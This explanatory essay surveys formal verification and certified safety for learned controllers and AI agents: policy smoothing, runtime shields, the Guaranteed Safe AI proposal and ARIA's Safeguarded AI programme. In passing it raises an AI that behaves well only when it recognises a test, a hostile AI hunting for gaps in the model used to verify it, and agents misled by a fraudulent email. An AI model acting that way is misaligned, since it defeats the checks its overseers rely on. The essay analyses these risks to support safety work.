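This is the same expression as for images. The proof treats a whole episode as a function that takes the noise and returns "above the threshold" or "below" it. That function includes the controller, the physics and every collision, and smoothing places no conditions on it. It can be discontinuous anywhere, and its equations and gradients aren't needed. Some certificates are therefore possible even without gradients.

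The proof for images assumes that the attacker fixes the change to the image before the noise is drawn. In an episode, an attacker who watches the controller's earlier actions learns something about the earlier noise and can use it to choose later changes. Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved that the bound still holds against such an attacker.

The guarantee weakens as episodes get longer. Suppose the controller exceeds the threshold in 95% of episodes, and the attacker can change each observation by a Euclidean length of up to 0.05σ. Over 100 steps, the changes have a combined length of up to 0.5σ, and the guaranteed probability of exceeding the threshold is 87%. Over 1,000 steps, the combined length reaches 1.58σ and the guarantee falls to 53%. Over 10,000 steps, it is practically zero. Adding more noise would help, but it also makes the controller worse at its task, so fewer episodes exceed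 the threshold even without an attack.

CROP offers a similar certificate for the total reward. It can also certify individual decisions by smoothing the scores that a controller gives to its possible actions. A search over the action sequences that an attacker could cause can then give a tighter bound on the reward.

Yang and colleagues consider the attacker in policy smoothing weaker than the one in CAROL, because random noise blurs the attacker's changes. That is fair, but the defender adds this noise deliberately. As with images, the guarantee covers only the smoothed controller.

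The certificate holds only if the environment stays the same. The attacker may falsify what the controller sees, but cannot change the friction of the floor, the weight of an object or how other agents behave. A certified ball-thrower is protected against a bounded error in its reading of the wall's position, but not against someone moving the wall. In a game, the certificate would cover tampering with the controller's view of the board only if the opponent plays as in the sampled episodes, so it would not cover a new opponent with a better strategy.

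### Checking each action at run time

The remaining strategy leaves the network unverified and puts a simpler program, called a shield, between it and the machine. The shield checks each action the network proposes. If the action could lead to danger, the shield replaces it with one from a fallback controller, such as full braking. The proof must cover the shield and the fallback, but the network can be any size or type.

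A shield that checks only one step ahead can allow an action that makes a crash unavoidable. The car from earlier travels at 30 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and needs 90 metres to stop. If the network makes one decision per second and the wall is 100 metres away, the shield allows another second at full speed because the car will still be 70 metres from the wall afterwards. By then, the car is too close to stop in time.

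Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning* that one-step shields react late and can let a system drift towards danger over several steps. In their experiments, such shields also reduced performance.

A better shield checks whether the fallback will still work after the proposed action. It lets the car continue at full speed only if at least 90 metres will remain afterwards, so it starts braking when the wall is less than 120 metres away. This is the same as keeping the earlier barrier function, v²/10 − d, at or below zero.

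The shield requires less information about the environment than a full proof would, but that information must be reliable. Its designers need an upper limit on the errors in measured speed and distance, and a lower limit on the car's deceleration under braking, but they don't need to predict everything the network might do. If ice halves the deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 180 metres to stop. A shield designed for a dry road would begin braking 120 metres from the wall, and the car would hit it at about 17 metres per second. Designing the shield for ice prevents this, but it then intervenes much earlier on dry roads too.

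Finding a barrier function is difficult when the equations are only partly known. Wang and colleagues' method applies to systems whose equations have a known form but contain unknown constants. It estimates the constants, trains the controller and searches for a barrier function at the same time. If no function meets all the conditions, the method measures the size of the violation and uses its gradient to adjust the controller. The resulting proof holds for the estimated constants and requires equations without jumps.

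Some systems cannot use stopping as a safe fallback, as a car can. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a walking robot falls over if its power is cut. The fallback for these systems has to be another controller with its own proof of safety.

Some systems can now compute reachable sets while they operate. Shen and Chou's tool took about 0.2 seconds to compute them for two seconds of flight by six drones, and they have also used it to plan for a real block-pushing robot. Their planner penalises plans with unsafe reachable sets but does not forbid them, so it is not strictly a shield. They suggest adding conformal margins to account for errors in the learned model.

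A monitor can also check whether the assumptions behind another guarantee still hold. If a conformal margin is expected to miss 1% of predictions, five or more misses in 100 independent predictions would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so they would suggest that the environment has changed. A monitor could also compare each camera image with the closest one that a generative model can produce, and switch to a fallback if the difference is too large. Such warnings are most useful when conditions change gradually, because they come too late if the first sign of a change is a collision.

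### What each guarantee depends on

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification on a learned model, as in CAROL | With high probability, a minimum reward under any allowed change to the observations | The model's error rarely exceeds a known limit, in any state | The environment jumps where the model does not, or errors grow over many steps |
| Generative model of a camera | Safety for every image that the model can produce | The model covers everything the camera will see | New weather, lighting or objects |
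| Zero-failure bound | At 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about 3/n after n clean trials | Trials are independent, and future cases come from the same source | An attacker looks for the rare failure, or conditions change |
| Conformal and scenario methods | Errors or final states stay within set limits in a stated share of cases | Past and future runs are exchangeable | A new controller or environment, or a dangerous jump among the permitted misses |
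| Policy smoothing and CROP | With a stated probability, or on average, a minimum reward despite limited tampering with observations | The environment behaves as it did in the sampled runs | A physical change, a new opponent or a very long episode |
| Shield with a verified fallback | Safety whatever the network proposes | Known limits on sensor errors and on how the environment responds to the fallback | The limits are wrong, the shield acts too late, or no safe fallback exists |

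## Could verification give safety guarantees for general-purpose AI agents?

Verification can guarantee some properties of the software around a general-purpose AI agent, such as which files the agent can open or how much money it can spend. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, for example by running programs, browsing the web or sending messages. Verification can't yet guarantee that the agent will do no harm, because nobody has a good enough model of the people and systems it deals with. AI has recently made it much easier to find proofs, but not much easier to check that their assumptions hold in the real world.

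### Why a condition on outputs is not enough

For an image classifier, a specification can define which outputs are acceptable, but whether an agent's output is harmful can depend on its effects. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to pay the rent, and an email from the landlord's address gives new bank details. The landlord may have changed banks, or a thief may have taken over the landlord's email account. The agent sees the same text in both cases, so a rule about its outputs must either allow the payment in both, which permits the theft, or forbid it in both, which stops the tenant from paying rent.

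A better rule might require the agent to phone the landlord first. The call could help the agent tell the two cases apart, depending on who answers.

Actions that are safe separately can also be harmful together. An agent can safely delete either a backup or the original files, but deleting both destroys the data.

A proof about harm must therefore cover the closed loop between the agent and its surroundings, as it does for an aircraft or a robot. But a general-purpose agent's surroundings include people, websites and other agents. Nobody has equations for how these behave, they can respond abruptly to small changes in wording, and some of them will adapt to exploit the agent.

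### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose writing down the assumptions about the surroundings and proving safety relative to them. Their approach has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, and gives evidence that others can check.

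Proofs about drones and cars already have this structure, with the equations of motion as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend it to AI systems whose actions affect society as a whole.

Like a reachable set, the world model can include more outcomes than are really possible, as long as it leaves out none that matter for safety. It can also use probabilities that engineers know, such as 1% of roads being icy. If they have no idea how common ice is, which is an example of what economists call Knightian uncertainty, the proof has to hold however common it is.

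The resulting guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of that limit, provided the estimate becomes accurate with enough computation. They want society to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also behave well only when it recognises a test. Even if it doesn't, test statistics are reliable only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car completes a million miles without a failure, they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. (The zero-failure formula gives only 63% confidence in this conclusion, and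 95% would take about three million miles.) But they point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars after getting used to them.

Proponents of such guarantees cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for using models, but an AI agent, unlike a bridge, might look for errors in the model used to verify it.

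In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control an AI far more intelligent than people, because even such an AI cannot do what is provably impossible. In their plan, computer chips would not run AI programs without a valid safety proof. DNA synthesis machines and drones would need their own proofs, so a terrorist group planning to release a virus would meet a barrier at every stage.

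No AI can make a proved theorem false, but the theorem is about the world model, and something impossible in the model may still be possible in the world. A hostile and very capable AI would have strong reason to look for differences between the two, as KataGo's opponents looked for weaknesses that its training had missed.

### Can anyone build the world model?

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that nobody can build such models for the dangers that matter most. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in a computer that helped it land, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would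 reduce the chance of failure only from about 50% to 40%.

Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a DNA synthesis machine keeps the risk of harmful uses below a chosen limit. Dickson replies that predicting precisely what a new virus would do requires simulating a human body over a period of years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the brain, took up 1.4 petabytes.

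Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that such a proof would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Martinez Suñe, defending the proposal, replied to Dickson that it doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. This correction is fair for the version by Dalrymple and colleagues, but Tegmark and Omohundro did write of AI that never lies or escapes.

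Dalrymple and colleagues allow over-approximation, which also makes an exact simulation unnecessary. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list. Drawing up the list requires knowledge of biology, but proving that the machine follows it doesn't. A short list would block a lot of legitimate research, and expanding it might let in a dangerous sequence.

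Omohundro answers that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify existing ones. This argument is convincing for circuits and bridges but helps less with people. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even with perfect knowledge of physics, we would need further facts about human cells to determine whether a molecule is toxic.

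The problem is hardest for an agent that talks to people. A critic commenting on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the model allows a person to react to a message in any way, every message could lead to harm, and only an agent that never writes to anyone would pass. To permit useful messages, the model has to rule out some reactions, and nobody can prove that no reader will ever have them. I know of no reply that solves this.

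A safety guarantee depends on the world model, so monitoring an agent while it runs can still help by detecting when events stop matching that model. Another comment on Ammann's post said that monitoring would be pointless if the agent's safety were really guaranteed. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall risk could then be about 1%, and only a better model or a timely warning would reduce it.

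Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one covered by the proof. Users of a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, treats this as an open problem and suggests that cryptographic proofs and secure hardware could help solve it.

### From power grids to software security

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tested the proposal in practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an energy grid, under mathematical safety guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

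The programme has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

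In 2026 the agency also dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This undermines the gatekeeper plan, because people could run an equally capable model without a gatekeeper. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

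The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties, working in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the results. The programme's earlier projects have mostly produced theory and groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. SAINT, an Oxford project on certifying AI agents, is still active, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. None of the results ARIA describes is a general-purpose agent with a safety guarantee, but the programme runs until the end of 2027.

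ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not to a discovery that world models are impossible. But the programme has moved towards software, where the world model is easiest to write, so it will provide less evidence about whether the original idea works for physical systems.

### Which obstacles AI removes

AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of major theorems. This matters for safety because the work of proving software correct has tended to grow quickly with the software's size. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small program called the trusted kernel checks every step. Dalrymple points out that feedback from a proof checker is also harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

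AI can also build the verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The tool combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and adjustable ReLU slopes with a new branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues report that it finished second in the 2026 contest with no results marked incorrect. An older verifier from the same lab, nnenum, came eleventh and had 58 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

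Vibecheck's clean record doesn't prove that it is sound, because the contest usually catches a false "proved" result only when another tool finds a counterexample. The project shows that AI can greatly shorten the work of building a good verifier, though Bak had been building verifiers for years, and a beginner with the same coding agent might not have done as well. It doesn't show that AI can make hard verification problems easy. Apart from its solver, which its developers call "maybe new", vibecheck relies on known methods, and it left 265 main-track problems unsolved, compared with the winner's 209.

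Some of that difficulty will remain however capable AI becomes. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to robustness is NP-complete. If NP and co-NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any proof system.

For the water tanks described earlier, no sound set of rules can prove every safe system safe. If one could, a program could decide whether any such system is safe by searching for a proof of safety and a failure at the same time, but that question is undecidable. Some defenders of the approach cite Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that every true safety property can be proved, but the theorem applies only to statements that follow from the chosen axioms.

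Engineers can avoid many hard cases by choosing systems that are easier to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes training neural networks, having AI turn what they learn into ordinary programs with proofs, and deploying only those programs. For example, the network that roughly computed the larger of two numbers could be replaced by a one-line program that computes it exactly and has a two-case proof. But nobody can specify mathematically what a dog looks like, so it is unclear what a proof about a dog-recognising program would establish. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doubts that it can compete with generally capable AI, and doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

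Better provers also make mistakes in the specification more important. Suppose an AI must write a program that sorts a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies it. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and the programme funds tools that help people examine both. AI can help by suggesting missing conditions and unusual cases. But if the same AI writes the program and the specification, one misunderstanding can affect both.

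A proof also cannot show that a world model matches the world. AI can quickly draft a model of a drug's effects, but researchers still have to check it against measurements in patients, which can take years.

Verification tools are also becoming easier to use. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes add-ons that let coding agents such as Claude Code choose and run more than 60 existing software verifiers. This spares users from learning each tool, but it doesn't make the tools more powerful. General software verifiers did poorly on the neural-network programs discussed earlier.

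### What can be certified around a language model

Worst-case proofs about a large language model's own weights are far out of reach for most properties of interest. Even the winner of the 2026 contest left many problems unresolved for two vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each. The designers of the contest's safeNLP problems suggest a more modest option, which is to verify a small classifier that screens messages before they reach the large model.

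Another option is a probabilistic certificate for a stated distribution of prompts. An engineer might write 100 dangerous requests and 100 ways of disguising them, which gives 10,000 combinations. The engineer then draws 1,000 of these at random, with repeats allowed, and has a judge decide whether the model's answer to each one is harmful. If three answers are harmful, then with 95% confidence, at most about 0.8% of the 10,000 combinations lead to harmful answers. The calculation doesn't require access to the model's weights.

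The certificate depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, the limit rises to about 1%. Like other guarantees from sampling, the certificate also offers little assurance against an attacker, who can keep trying combinations or invent a disguise the engineer didn't think of. For an agent, the engineer also has to sample the websites, files and people it will encounter, so the distribution itself becomes a world model.

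Proofs about the software around the model can cover every attacker, because they don't depend on what the model does. Suppose an agent can make payments only through a small program that keeps a running total s of approved payments, starting at zero. When the agent requests a payment p, which can't be negative, the program approves it only if s + p is at most £100, and then adds p to s. Since s starts below £100 and no approved payment can take it above £100, it never exceeds that limit. This holds for any text the model could produce, including text influenced by a malicious web page.

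Even a program this simple can go wrong. If the total spent, s, is £60 and two copies of the agent each request £40 at the same moment, the program may check both requests before updating s. It then approves both, bringing the total to £140. A proof has to cover overlapping requests, and it also assumes that the agent has no other way to pay.

The operating system can enforce that last assumption by keeping programs apart. The best-known verified example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Ammann reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in an American military research programme, including on a helicopter. Dalrymple has suggested building a verified firewall next, to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

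These proofs work because programmers wrote the rules that govern files, payments and network connections, so the world model can be almost exact. The proofs can't establish whether a permitted action is wise. In the rent example, a spending limit would cap how much the thief could steal, but the payment program would still have no way to check whether the money was going to the thief or the landlord.
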